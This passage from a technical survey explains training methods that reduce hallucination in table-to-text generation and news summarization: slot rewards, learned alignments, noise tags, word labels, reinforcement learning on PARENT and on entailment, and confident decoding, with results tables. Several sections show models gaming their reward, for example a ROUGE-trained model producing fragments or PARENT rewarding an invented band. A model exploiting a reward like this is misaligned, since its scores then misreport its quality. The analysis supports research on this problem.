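|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the NAME is in FAMILY with SIZE screen and cost about PRICE" | Audio | Price | −2 | 50% |
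| First revision: "the NAME is a nice television in FAMILY with a SIZE screen" | Audio | None | −1 | 25% |
| Third revision (shortened): the NAME is very nice in the FAMILY family, with SIZE and AUDIO | None | None | 0 | 0% |

A second network makes these revisions. At each position it either copies a word from the faulty template or generates a new one, and it repeats the process until the slots match or it reaches a limit. Li and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces a text, a program scores it, and an update makes high-scoring texts more probable. The update follows

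$$\nabla J=(r-b)\sum_{j}\nabla\log\pi(a_j\mid h_j),$$

where $\pi(a_j\mid h_j)$ is the probability of the *j*-th choice given the choices so far, *r* is the reward, and *b* is a baseline that the reward has to beat. The full reward gives equal weight to the slot count, a fluency score, and a score for making the edits that would turn the faulty template into the reference.

On four datasets the slot error rate fell to between 0.11% and 0.35%, compared with 0.16% to 0.63% for the best earlier model. Removing the slot reward raised the rate on laptop descriptions from 0.29% to 0.75%. Human ratings are better evidence than the slot error rate, because training targets almost the same quantity as that rate. Raters scored texts about televisions on whether they contained all the specified information and nothing extra. The revisions raised the best earlier model's score from 4.63 to 4.86 out of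 5.

The slots also let Li and colleagues create training examples with deliberate mistakes, by pairing a dialogue act with a template written for slightly different slots. Without these examples, the error rate on laptops was 0.83%, so they mattered at least as much as the reward.

The count covers only the placeholders. The final television text calls the set "very nice", which a recommendation might justify, but calling it "waterproof" would not have changed the count.

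### Learning which words express which facts

Most sources come with no slots marked in the text. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2018), in *Bootstrapping Generators from Noisy Data*, used facts from DBpedia and the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies. People had edited the two independently. In one biography, the film-maker Robert Flaherty was married to Frances H. Flaherty "from 1914", but the facts include only

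his wife's name and not the date of the marriage. Such phrases are common in biographies, so a model learns to add them, much as it learns to supply a drummer's band.

To find the supported words, Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata used multi-instance learning, which learns about individual items from labels on whole groups. Here the only label is that a sentence and a set of facts describe the same person. Nobody marks which word expresses which fact. One network turns each fact *i* into a vector $\mathbf p_i$, and another turns each word *t* into a vector $\mathbf w_t$. The similarity of a set of facts *P* and a sentence *s* is

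$$S_{P,s}=\sum_{t}\max_i\;\mathbf p_i\cdot\mathbf w_t,$$

so each word counts through its best-matching fact. Training then makes true pairs more similar than mismatched ones, by minimising

$$\max(0,\,1+S_{P,s'}-S_{P,s})+\max(0,\,1+S_{P',s}-S_{P,s}),$$

where $s'$ is a sentence about someone else and $P'$ is someone else's facts. (The paper prints these subtractions the other way round, which would make true pairs the least similar, contrary to its own description.) To separate Flaherty's sentence from other people's, the networks have to give "married" and "Frances" a high product with the fact about his wife. A word whose best product exceeds a threshold counts as aligned.

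Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata trained the aligner on 796,446 sentences paired with sets of facts, with no labels on the words. Two annotators aligned another 132 sentences by hand, which were used to tune the aligner and measure its accuracy. Crowdworkers also rewrote 200 biographies to remove unsupported content, and these were used only for evaluation. Later accounts differ on how much manual labelling the method took. Rebuffel, Soulier and colleagues (2020), in *PARENTing via Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, describe the aligner as a classifier trained "using a manually annotated dataset", which the original paper doesn't support.

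The generator's reward is the share of its words that appear among the reference's aligned words. In the Flaherty example, the aligned words include "married", "to", "Frances" and "Flaherty". A model that writes just those four words scores 4/4. If it adds "from 1914", it scores 4/6, minus a small penalty because the year is not in the facts. The reward does not penalise omissions, so it favours short texts.

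Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata also tried using the alignments without reinforcement learning, by training the generator to predict both each word of the reference and whether that word is aligned. Crowdworkers ranked five texts for each person by faithfulness and fluency.

| System | BLEU against the rewritten biographies | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written templates | 6.4 | 3.72 |
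| Standard training | 35.9 | 3.02 |
| With the alignment reward | 35.7 | 2.91 |
| With alignment prediction | 37.2 | 2.90 |
| Rewritten biography | – | 2.27 |

The gains are small. The reward made texts shorter, as expected, and did not prevent basic errors. When the subject was the British swimmer Aaron Moores, the model trained with the reward wrote about a "Donald Moores" from the United States.

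Poor alignments probably explain part of this. Their F-score against manual alignments was 0.36, while the two annotators agreed with each other at 0.72. The learned alignments did worse in a later test. In *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (2021), Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues had people mark the unsupported words in 300 WikiBio sentences, and the alignments classified only 46.9% of the words correctly. The precision and recall in the same test imply that about 23% of the words were unsupported, so accepting every word would have been correct about 77% of the time. In one case the alignments rejected nearly a whole sentence about the golfer Ryan Moore, including "golfer" and "PGA Tour", although both are in his table. Some of the gap may come from differences in the data, because Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata had filtered WikiBio and replaced numbers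 with placeholders, while Rebuffel and colleagues used it unchanged.

### Telling the model how noisy each example is

A much simpler label is a single score for each training pair. Filippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, estimates how much of each reference the source does not support, uses that estimate to sort the training pairs into five equal groups, and adds a tag for the group to the start of the source. The model then trains on all the pairs as usual. The tag helps predict how much unsupported content follows, so the model learns to connect the two. At generation time, the developer always supplies the tag for the group with the least unsupported content. The tag is a control code, an extra input that sets a property of the output. Earlier systems had used control codes to set length or tense.

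Filippova estimates the noise in two ways. One is the share of the reference's distinct words $W_y$ that do not occur in the source's words $W_x$:

$$\mathrm{hal}_{\text{WO}}=1-\frac{|W_y\cap W_x|}{|W_y|}.$$

The WikiBio reference "Kian Emadi (born 29 July 1992) is a British track cyclist" has 11 words. Only "Kian", "Emadi" and "track" are in his table, so the score is 1 − 3/11, or 0.73. The date and nationality really are unsupported, but the score also counts "is", "a" and "cyclist" as unsupported, even though the table contains "track cycling".

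The other estimate compares two models with the same design. One, $p_{\text{LM}}$, trains on the references alone and predicts each word from the words before it. The other, $p_{\text{LM}_x}$, also gets the source. A word counts as noise if the model with the source predicted a different word and also gave the actual word a lower probability than the model without the source did:

$$\mathrm{hal}_{\text{LM}}=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\mathbf 1\big[\hat y_t\neq y_t\ \text{and}\ p_{\text{LM}}(y_t)>p_{\text{LM}_x}(y_t)\big],$$

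where $\hat y_t$ is the prediction of the model with the source. Suppose a table gives someone's name and the occupation "writer", and the reference calls them "a French writer". After "is a", the model with the source puts most of its probability on "writer" and very little on "French". The model without the source spreads its probability over many continuations, including nationalities, so it gives "French" more. The word therefore counts as noise. In a six-word sentence with no other such word, the score is 1/6.

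This second estimate can account for simple inferences. One reference calls Ozren Nedoklan "a Yugoslav footballer and manager", although his table has no field for occupation. Word overlap gives the reference a high noise score, but the comparison of models gives it zero, because his clubs and his years as a manager make those occupations predictable.

Filippova tested the tags on WikiBio and collected three human ratings for each of 200 outputs per model. Raters could accept facts that follow from the input table with ordinary background knowledge. The last row shows results for a model by Tian and colleagues (2019) that changes the generator to make it rely more on the source.

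| Model | Fluent | Faithful | Faithful or mostly faithful | Table cells conveyed | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90% | 51% | 67% | 4.5 | 51.8 |
| Tag from word overlap | 93% | 76% | 82% | 4.3 | 51.7 |
| Tag from comparing models | 96% | 66% | 80% | 4.5 | 50.9 |
| Tian and colleagues' model | 95% | 68% | 92% | 4.1 | 51.4 |

The tags raised the share of faithful sentences by 15 to 25 points with no human labels beyond the references. PARENT scores barely changed, because precision rose while recall fell. Some of the word-overlap tag's gain may come from writing less, since Filippova concedes that its cleanest group may consist largely of the shortest references. Writing less explains the other tag's gain less well, because the model with that tag conveyed as many table cells as the standard model.

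Discarding the noisy pairs worked less well than tagging them. A model trained on only the cleanest fifth of the pairs had almost the same PARENT precision as the standard model (76.3 against 75.9), but its recall fell from 42.0 to 37.7 and its BLEU score from 41.0 to 31.9. With tags, the model can still learn grammar and vocabulary from a reference that contains an invented fact. Other researchers adopted the idea quickly. *Generating Faithful Text From a Knowledge Graph with Noisy Reference Text* (2023) uses three tags for text about linked facts, and Roit and colleagues used control codes as a baseline for entailment rewards.

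### Labelling each word

A single score cannot separate the supported part of Emadi's sentence from the rest. Rebuffel and colleagues therefore label every word and use its label to decide which part of the model learns from that word.

Each noun, adjective or number *w* first gets a score against each field *f* of the table:

$$\mathrm{align}(w,f)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } w \text{ occurs in } f,\\[2pt] \left(\dfrac{c-m}{M-m}\right)^{2} & \text{if } c\ge m,\\[6pt] 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

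where *c* is how often the word and the field occur together across the dataset, *M* is the highest such count for that field, and *m* is a minimum of 5. "Cyclist" can therefore earn credit from a field about cycling even though the words differ. The word keeps its best score over all the fields. A parser, a program that finds the grammatical structure of a sentence, then divides the sentence into short statements, and every word in a statement receives the average score of its nouns, adjectives and numbers. Words scoring above 0.4 count as supported. The averaging keeps "born 29 July 1992" together, so the labels don't cut a phrase in half.

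The generator has three decoders, or branches, which Rebuffel and colleagues call content, hallucination and fluency. At each word, the model combines their internal states $d_t^f$ with weights that sum to one:

$$d_t=\sum_{f=1}^{3}\omega_t^f\,d_t^f.$$

During training, the fluency branch always has a weight of 0.5. The other 0.5 goes to the content branch if the label marks the next word as supported, and to the hallucination branch if it doesn't. For example, the table doesn't mention the nationality in the reference "Giuseppe Mariani was an Italian art director", so the hallucination branch gets the other 0.5 for "Italian". This lets the model train on the whole sentence without training the content branch to produce that word.

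The labels aren't known in advance when the model generates text, so the developer fixes the weights. With the hallucination branch turned off, PARENT precision was 80.4 and recall was 45.0. A weight of 0.1 for that branch gave the best balance, with precision at 79.0 and recall at 46.4. At 0.3, precision fell to 53.9 and recall to 33.0.

On WikiBio, raters found 76.6% of the multi-branch model's sentences factual, compared with only 32.0% of the references. Rebuffel and colleagues count a sentence as factual if it contains nothing that the table doesn't support. The model conveyed 4.46 table cells on average, almost the same as the references (4.47). A standard model trained on references with the flagged words deleted had a higher factual share (86.1%), but it conveyed fewer cells (4.07) and produced some broken sentences, such as one that ended "is a."

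The automatic evidence is weaker. Rebuffel and colleagues report that the share of hallucinated words fell from 4.20% with a standard model to 1.43% with theirs, but they measured this with the same labelling program that guided the training. An error in the program would affect both the training and the measurement. PARENT precision was slightly higher for the standard model (79.8 against 79.0).

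They also ran a harder test on ToTTo, using the original web sentences as references instead of the versions annotators had cleaned. The input contained only the cells annotators had highlighted, so this test did rely on labels on the source.

| Model | Factual | Fluent | PARENT precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20.6% | 26.5% | 56.6 |
| Flagged words deleted | 50.0% | 8.8% | 56.7 |
| Filippova's tag (word overlap) | 32.4% | 38.2% | 77.6 |
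| Multi-branch | 55.9% | 50.0% | 50.4 |

The raters preferred the multi-branch model, although it had the lowest PARENT precision. The tagged model had the highest PARENT precision because it copied cells without forming sentences, as in "Output voltage range 1.25 - 37 - 37." Rebuffel and colleagues suggest that too few references were clean enough for the tagged model to learn what a clean sentence looks like. The human percentages are all multiples of 1/34, so the raters probably judged only 34 texts per model. The gap between 55.9% and 32.4% would then be eight texts (19 against 11).

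### What the labels buy and where they fail

The four methods need very different amounts of human work.

| Method | What the label marks | Human labels behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Slot reward | Slots in the input and the text | A dialogue act for every example |
| Learned alignments | Words that express a fact | 132 hand-aligned sentences, for tuning and testing |
| Noise tags | How much of a reference lacks support | None beyond the source-reference pairs |
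| Word labels | Which words lack support | Labels for setting the threshold and for training the language tools |

Slots give an exact count of omissions and additions, but only for items on a fixed list and only if the text contains recognisable placeholders. Even in dialogue systems, the text often lacks them. The system in *Stochastic Language Generation in Dialogue using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) needed a separate network to check slots that a program couldn't routinely replace with placeholders. According to *Interpretable NLG for Task-oriented Dialogue Systems with Heterogeneous Rendering Machines* (2020), most slots in E2E, a dataset of restaurant descriptions, are paraphrased or only implied.

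A model that interprets the text can handle rewording better than a program that matches strings. In *Adaptive Natural Language Generation for Task-oriented Dialogue via Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a language-understanding model predicts the dialogue act from the generated text, and the evaluation compares its prediction with the original act. But that model trains on the same labelled dialogues as the generator, so it doesn't reduce the amount of labelling needed.

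Slot counting also assumes that the text should convey the whole source, which is wrong for most tables. A WikiBio table has 12 fields on average, and Rebuffel and colleagues' raters found that a reference conveys between four and five cells. If each field were a slot, a typical human-written sentence would miss seven or eight slots and get a reward of about −7 or −8, even before its additions were counted. A model could get a higher reward by listing every field, including the image size. In their 2020 paper, Rebuffel and colleagues raise the same objection to methods that train a generator so that another program can reconstruct the table from its text. The other three methods avoid this problem because they don't require full coverage. However, they leave the choice of content mostly to the references, so they do little to prevent important omissions.

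Computed labels remove most of the manual work but introduce errors. Rebuffel and colleagues' word labels agreed with people's on 87.5% of words, compared with 77% for accepting every word. They missed about 40% of the unsupported words, and about a fifth of the words they flagged did have support. For example, one table describes a banker's region as "ex-Asia", but the method labels the words "excluding Asia" in the reference as unsupported. Rebuffel and colleagues also expect the method to work poorly on tables made up mainly of numbers, such as basketball statistics, because how often a number and a field occur together is little evidence of whether the number is right.

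Random errors of this kind may partly cancel out over hundreds of thousands of examples, but systematic ones do not. Filippova's comparison of models is vulnerable to systematic errors because the model that sees the source is trained on the same noisy references it helps assess. If it has learned to add a stock phrase such as "from 1914" to every marriage, it will predict the phrase correctly, and the phrase will count as clean. The cleanest tag would then not reduce one of the most common kinds of unsupported text.

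## Rewarding overlap with the source table: reinforcement learning on PARENT

A reward can also work without labels on the source or the reference. In their 2020 paper, Rebuffel and colleagues used PARENT as the reward because it compares the generated text with both the table and the reference. They needed only the table-reference pairs that ordinary training already uses.

### One training step

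Training starts with a model that has already learned from the references in the ordinary way. For each table *T*, the model writes two texts. It draws each word of the candidate $Y^c$ at random, according to the probabilities it gives the possible next words. For the baseline $Y^b$ it always takes the most probable word, which is called greedy decoding. The reward is the difference between their scores:

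$$r=\mathrm{PARENT}(Y^c)-\mathrm{PARENT}(Y^b).$$

The loss for this step is

$$\mathcal{L}_{rl}=-\,r\sum_{t}\log P_\theta(y^c_t\mid y^c_1,\dots,y^c_{t-1},T).$$

This has the same form as the update for the slot reward. The greedy text's score is the baseline, and a candidate that scores below it becomes less probable. The baseline also corrects for difficulty. When the table doesn't support most of a reference, almost any faithful text scores poorly, so the raw score would be a weak measure of whether the model had improved.

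Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, introduced this use of the greedy text, and the method is called self-critical because the model's own best attempt sets the standard. Subtracting a baseline *b* doesn't change the average direction of the updates, since

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla\log P_\theta(Y)\big]=b\sum_Y\nabla P_\theta(Y)=b\,\nabla 1=0,$$

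but it makes them vary less from one sample to the next. Earlier methods often trained a second network to predict the reward, whereas the greedy text costs only one more pass through the model. Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, later reported better results from a different baseline at no extra cost.

Rebuffel and colleagues left PARENT's coverage term, the share of the table's records that appear in the text, out of the reward. Coverage is slow to compute and conflicts with tasks in which the writer should choose which records to include. The reward combines the precision *P* of the text and its recall *R* against the reference as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

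In the earlier example, Ann Lee's table gives her occupation as drummer and her birthplace as Leeds. Her reference is "Ann Lee is a drummer with Foxglove", a band the table doesn't mention. Say the greedy text is "Ann Lee is a drummer from York" and the sampled text ends "from Leeds" instead. With simple word overlap as the test of support, precision is 0.70 for the York sentence and 0.79 for the Leeds sentence, and recall is 0.77 for both. Their PARENT scores are 0.736 and 0.782, so the reward is about 0.045. The loss is −0.045 times the log-probability of the Leeds sentence, and the update makes "Leeds" more likely after "from" and every other word, including "York", less likely.

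### Keeping the text fluent

A model trained only on such a reward can raise its score with text that reads badly. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) showed this in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, where they trained a model to summarize news articles with ROUGE as the reward. Five raters scored the summaries of each of 100 articles from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
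|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward alone | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

One summary from the model trained on the reward alone trailed off into fragments such as "The race." and "And.", yet its ROUGE score was 50, compared with about 42 for the ordinary model's summary of the same article. The remedy was to mix the two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}=\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{rl}+(1-\gamma)\,\mathcal{L}_{ml},$$

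where $\mathcal{L}_{ml}$ is the ordinary loss on the reference.

Rebuffel and colleagues used this formula and first tried γ = 0.9987, a value they attribute to Paulus and colleagues, whose paper gives 0.9984. PARENT scores rose well above those of earlier models, but fluency collapsed and BLEU fell to less than half its usual level. The text stayed fluent with γ = 0.9.

Setting γ to 0.9987 or 0.9 makes more difference than the numbers suggest, because the reward *r* is small. In the Ann Lee example, the log-probability of each sampled word is weighted by γ*r*, and that of each reference word by 1 − γ. When γ is 0.9987, these weights are 0.045 and 0.0013, so the reward counts about 35 times as much as the reference. When γ is 0.9, they are 0.041 and 0.1, so the reference counts about two and a half times as much as the reward.

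That can't be the whole explanation, since Paulus and colleagues got readable summaries with almost the same γ. PARENT itself probably contributed. Its precision rewards table words in any order, but rewards a linking word such as "from" only if the reference uses it. "Ann Lee is a drummer Leeds" therefore scores 0.85, while the grammatical version with "from" scores 0.78. Only a strong incentive to match the reference keeps a model from dropping such words.

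Ghosh, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *How Helpful is Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Table-to-Text Generation?*, found the same trade-off with other rewards. The text degenerated when the reward had too much weight, but the reward had little effect if the ordinary loss was weighted too heavily.

### Results on WikiBio and WebNLG

Rebuffel and colleagues applied the method to an LSTM (a recurrent network) and a Transformer (the design behind today's language models). Both could copy words from the source table. Each cell in the table below gives the score before and after reinforcement learning.

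| Dataset and model | BLEU | PARENT precision | PARENT recall | PARENT F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiBio, LSTM | 42.80 → 44.17 | 78.70 → 80.01 | 45.16 → 46.60 | 55.10 → 56.72 |
| WikiBio, Transformer | 41.09 → 42.40 | 80.02 → 80.37 | 44.31 → 45.83 | 54.74 → 56.15 |
| WebNLG, LSTM | 54.9 → 63.20 | 73.15 → 74.51 | 69.91 → 70.68 | 69.67 → 71.27 |
| WebNLG, Transformer | 53.45 → 57.07 | 75.17 → 75.06 | 64.15 → 66.70 | 67.38 → 69.01 |

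Rebuffel and colleagues conclude that the method reduces both hallucinations and omissions, but the evidence is more consistent for omissions. Recall rose significantly in all four cases, while precision, which reflects hallucinations, rose significantly only for the LSTM on WikiBio. PARENT was also both the reward and the evaluation metric, although the evaluation restored the coverage term that the reward left out, so we would expect some gain whether or not the texts improved. BLEU is not much more independent of the reward, because PARENT also gives credit for matching the reference.

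These gains did not come from a change in text length. On WikiBio, the LSTM's average length went from 19.2 words to 19.8. The LSTM did copy more from the table, and in texts of under 30 words the number of copied words rose from 9.25 to 9.94. Before reinforcement learning, precision was a point lower in longer texts than in shorter ones, and afterwards it was the same in both.

Human ratings are a check that doesn't depend on PARENT. Raters compared the references, the LSTM trained with the PARENT reward, and a competing model by Liu and colleagues (2019), which was trained with a different reward and had an attention mechanism designed to cover every field of the table.

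| Text | Fluent or mostly fluent | Factual | Table cells conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiBio references | 91.7% | 32.1% | 4.25 |
| Liu and colleagues' model | 84.5% | 58.3% | 4.45 |
| LSTM with the PARENT reward | 94.0% | 72.6% | 4.22 |

"Factual" again means supported by the table. The paper reports a sample of 100 tables, but all the percentages are multiples of 1/84, so the raters probably judged 84 texts from each system. The lead over the rival would then be 12 texts (61 against 49).

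The raters never saw the same LSTM without reinforcement learning. The study therefore shows that the finished system was more faithful than one other system with a different design, but not how much of its 72.6% came from the reward. An LSTM that can copy from the table might have scored nearly as well without it. Results from other studies can't settle this, because their raters followed different rules. Filippova's raters found 51% of an ordinary model's sentences faithful, while in another study, described below, the figure for a model of the same type as Rebuffel and colleagues' LSTM was 79.6%.

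### What the reward depends on

The table below shows a side effect of leaving coverage out of the reward. It scores several endings for "Ann Lee is a drummer", including one with an invented band called Redstart.

| Ending | Precision | Recall against the reference | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "from York" (the greedy text) | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.74 | – |
| "from Leeds" | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 | +0.05 |
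| (nothing further) | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.87 | +0.13 |
| "with Redstart" | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.88 | +0.14 |

The text with the invented band gets the highest reward because the reference also says "drummer with". Adding the true birthplace gets a lower reward than stopping early. If coverage had the same weight as recall, as in the evaluation, the text with the invented band would score 0.81, below both faithful texts (0.83 with Leeds and 0.84 when stopping early). One phrase affects the reward less in a typical WikiBio reference of 26 words, and other people's references do mention birthplaces. But if thousands of references use the same stock phrase to introduce unsupported facts, training will repeatedly reward that phrase.

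Ji and colleagues describe a variant, PARENT-T, that ignores the reference and compares the text only with the table. "With Redstart" would get no reward for resembling "with Foxglove". But "is a" would get no reward either, so fluency would depend entirely on the ordinary loss.

The reward also relies on PARENT where it is least accurate. Each step compares two texts about the same table, and on such pairs PARENT agreed with human judgements only about 60% of the time. Dhingra and colleagues repeat a warning that raising a score is meaningless if the measure agrees poorly with human judgements of individual texts.

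PARENT doesn't need human labels because the table already provides much of the information they would. Someone has reduced the subject to a short list of facts, so a word's presence in the table is decent evidence that the text may use it. Presence in a news article is much weaker evidence, because the article contains hundreds of words and any of them would count as supported. "Angela Moore was back home resting", a false summary of the article about B.B. King, would get nearly full credit because the article mentions both Moore and the resting. The method therefore needs a different test of support to work on free text.

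Tables that describe several people or things cause the same problem. In an example from Rebuffel and colleagues, "James Harden scored 20 points" could get a high PARENT score if any player in the game had scored 20. They consider PARENT suitable for WikiBio and WebNLG, which they class as single-entity datasets. Yet they also describe WebNLG's inputs as sets of facts that include several entities, so PARENT could fail to penalise a text that swapped two of them.

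Adding more rewards of this kind does not solve the problem. Ghosh and colleagues combined BLEU with measures of fluency, repetition and the share of the table's values that the text mentioned. That share rose from 0.82 to 0.89, but the models still hallucinated, for example by naming the right football club and the wrong league. Of their rewards, only BLEU penalised added facts. More recent work on tables has replaced word overlap with an entailment classifier. *RSAT* (2026) trains small language models to answer from tables and cite their evidence, and reports 3.7 times the faithfulness of supervised fine-tuning alone. When its researchers removed parts of the reward in turn, only the entailment score proved essential.

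### Attention in place of a reward

Tian, Narayan and colleagues (2019), in *Sticking to the Facts*, suspected that models hallucinate when they write a content word without attending to the source. Their method, confident decoding, uses the model's attention, which determines how much each part of the source contributes to the next word, rather than a reward or word matching. For example, given the table for Frank Lino, which includes the caption "FBI surveillance photo", an ordinary model wrote that he was a "criminal defense attorney". He was in fact a member of a crime family, but the table doesn't include that. The model may have written the phrase only because it sounds natural after "American".

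For each word $y_t$, the method computes a confidence score

$$C_t=A_t+(1-A_t)\,P_B(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}),\qquad A_t=\frac{2\lVert a_t\rVert}{\lVert a_t\rVert+\lVert h_t\rVert+\lVert a_t+h_t\rVert}.$$

Here $a_t$ is the information that attention brings from the source, and $h_t$ is the model's memory of the text so far. $A_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the source contributes. $P_B$ is the word's probability under a separate language model that learns only common sentence patterns. A word such as "is" might have an $A_t$ of 0.3 and a $P_B$ of 0.9, which gives a confidence of 0.93. A name taken from the table might have an $A_t$ of 0.8 and a $P_B$ near zero, which gives 0.8. If "attorney" has an $A_t$ of 0.3 and a $P_B$ of 0.01, its confidence is 0.31.

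During training, the method randomly keeps or skips each reference word, and the generator learns only from the kept words. The odds of keeping a word are proportional to $C_t^{\rho}$, where $C_t$ is the word's confidence score and the model learns ρ along with its other parameters. On WikiBio, ρ settled at about 3.4, so a word with a confidence of 0.9 has roughly 40 times the odds of one with 0.3. At generation time, the method also uses the score to favour high-confidence words, and it can also delete any word whose score is below a set threshold.

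Unlike Rebuffel and colleagues, Tian and colleagues had people rate the base models as well, on 500 texts per model. The raters accepted anything that either the table or the reference supported.

| Model | BLEU | PARENT precision | PARENT recall | Faithful | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with copying | 41.07 | 77.59 | 42.12 | 79.6% | 93.6% |
| + confident decoding | 38.10 | 79.52 | 40.60 | 86.8% | 94.6% |
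| Transformer encoder, LSTM decoder | 42.50 | 77.11 | 40.62 | 75.6% | 95.2% |
| + confident decoding, threshold 0.5 | 41.67 | 80.18 | 42.45 | 79.4% | 97.0% |
| + confident decoding, threshold 0.8 | 40.21 | 80.38 | 41.47 | 84.8% | 89.6% |

Human raters found text from the system in the second row as fluent as the base model's. Rebuffel and colleagues, who compared their own system with it, described it as sacrificing fluency for faithfulness, citing its low BLEU score, but the lower score probably reflects shorter sentences (17 words on average instead of 19). When the threshold was 0.8, the share of fully fluent sentences did fall, from 95.2% to 89.6%.

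Confident decoding raised the LSTM's precision by 1.9 points and the PARENT reward raised it by 1.3, on slightly different base models. The methods differ more clearly in recall, which fell by 1.5 points with confident decoding and rose by 1.4 with the reward. For a task where an invented fact is much worse than a missing one, confident decoding is better supported because its human evaluation included the base model.

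Since the confidence score doesn't use the table's structure, Tian and colleagues suggest it could also work for summarization and translation, though they tested it only on data-to-text generation. Attention measures how much the source contributes to a word, but not whether the word is right. A model that attended closely to "FBI" while writing "attorney" would get a high confidence score, and so would one that copied James Harden's points from another player's row.

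## Rewarding entailment: reinforcement learning for news summaries

Word overlap is a poor test of whether a news article supports its summary, so Roit and colleagues based the reward on an NLI classifier's estimate of the probability that the article entails the summary. They call this method Reinforcement Learning with Entailment Feedback (RLEF). The articles used at this stage need no labels or reference summaries, so a developer could include articles that nobody has summarized. Before this stage, the summarizer is trained on article-reference pairs in the ordinary way, and the classifier is trained on the human-labelled text pairs in ANLI.

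### The reward and the drift penalty

An NLI classifier expects complete sentences, so it can't judge a half-written summary. RLEF therefore gives every word an entailment reward of zero until the model writes the symbol that ends the summary. The reward at that point is

$$r^{\text{NLI}}=\log P(\text{entailment}\mid x,y),$$

where *x* is the article and *y* is the finished summary. The logarithm makes clear failures much more costly than doubtful cases. A probability of 0.9 gives a reward of −0.11, 0.5 gives −0.69, and 0.01 gives −4.6.

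Nothing in this reward asks for a useful summary. "The article is about a company" could score almost as high as a good one. Rebuffel and colleagues had kept their text fluent by mixing in the ordinary loss on the references. RLEF needs no references for this, because it compares the model with its own starting point. For each word, it adds

$$r^{\text{KL}}_t=\log\frac{\pi_0(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)},$$

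where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. If the starting model gave a word a probability of 0.1 and the new model gives it 0.4, the term is log 0.25, or −1.39. Averaged over the model's own texts, the sum of these terms is minus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A weight α sets the balance between the two parts:

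$$R=(1-\alpha)\,r^{\text{NLI}}+\alpha\sum_t r^{\text{KL}}_t.$$

The effect of α is easier to see in the ideal model that would maximise the average of *R*. That model would write each summary with a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y\mid x)\;P(\text{entailment}\mid x,y)^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}.$$

Roit and colleagues tried α = 0.1, which makes the exponent 9, and α = 0.2, which makes it 4. In one of their examples, the starting model wrote that operating profits had fallen "for the second year in a row", although the article reported only a recent decline. Suppose that model is three times as likely to include the phrase as to omit it, and the classifier gives the summary 0.5 with the phrase and 0.9 without it. The ideal model would be 66 times as likely to omit the phrase as to include it when α is 0.1, but only 3.5 times as likely when α is 0.2. The penalty therefore preserves the starting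 model's faults as well as its strengths, and that model learned from references, most of which contain unsupported details.

The updates work as they do with the PARENT reward, except that the baseline comes from a second network that predicts the reward, rather than from the greedy text. This network trains alone for the first 5,000 steps, because poor predictions would push the summarizer in the wrong direction. One run took about 17 hours on 64 of Google's TPU chips, and the search for good settings took 24 runs.

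### Results on XSum

Roit and colleagues tested RLEF on XSum with T5-XXL, a language model with 11 billion parameters. They also tried two simpler uses of the same classifier. They trained a "filtered" model only on pairs whose reference summary the classifier labelled as entailed by the article, and a "tagged" model on all pairs, with a control code giving the classifier's label for each reference.

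| | Ordinary training | Filtered | Tagged | RLEF, α = 0.2 | RLEF, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed, by the same classifier | 63.9% | 74.5% | 71.6% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Q² | 41.1 | 43.0 | 43.3 | 48.4 | 54.8 |
| Fully supported, by human raters | 27.3% | 31.3% | – | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Captures the main idea | 61.6% | 61.3% | – | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Concise | 35.0% | 34.3% | – | 45.3% | 61.0% |
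| ROUGE-L | 37.6 | 36.2 | 37.6 | 37.3 | 34.8 |
| Summary words found in the article | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.8% | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.7 | 20.9 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

The two RLEF models differ in more than α, because the one with α = 0.1 also sampled its words more randomly.

The rise in entailment from 63.9% to 94.7% is weak evidence of better summaries because, as in the PARENT experiments, the reward was also the measure. Q², which checks a summary using questions about it, was not used in training. Its rise from 41.1 to 54.8 suggests that the model did more than learn to score well on one classifier, although Q² also uses an NLI model to compare answers and may make some of the same errors as that classifier.

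The human ratings are the strongest evidence. Three raters judged each model's summaries of 100 articles and had to answer "no" if any detail lacked support. The share of positive answers rose from 27.3% to 56.6%. Roit and colleagues give a margin of error of about 5 or 6 points, but they treat all 300 ratings as independent even though each summary received three. Counting only the 100 summaries would widen the margin to about 10 points, which is still far smaller than the 29-point gain. The 8-point lead of the α = 0.2 model over the filtered model is much less certain.

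The classifier still accepted far more summaries than the human raters did, 95% against 57% for the α = 0.1 model. The gap had been almost as large before reinforcement learning (64% against 27%), so there is little sign that the model had specifically learned to exploit the classifier's errors. Instead, the training seems to have left in place the errors that the classifier couldn't detect. By majority vote, 39 of the 100 summaries were not fully supported, and 28 of those had small additions such as a name, number or job title. One called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article never gave his job. Roit and colleagues consider the title correct and suspect that the classifier accepted such details because it had learned them in its own training. If so, it was rewarding factuality instead of faithfulness to the article.

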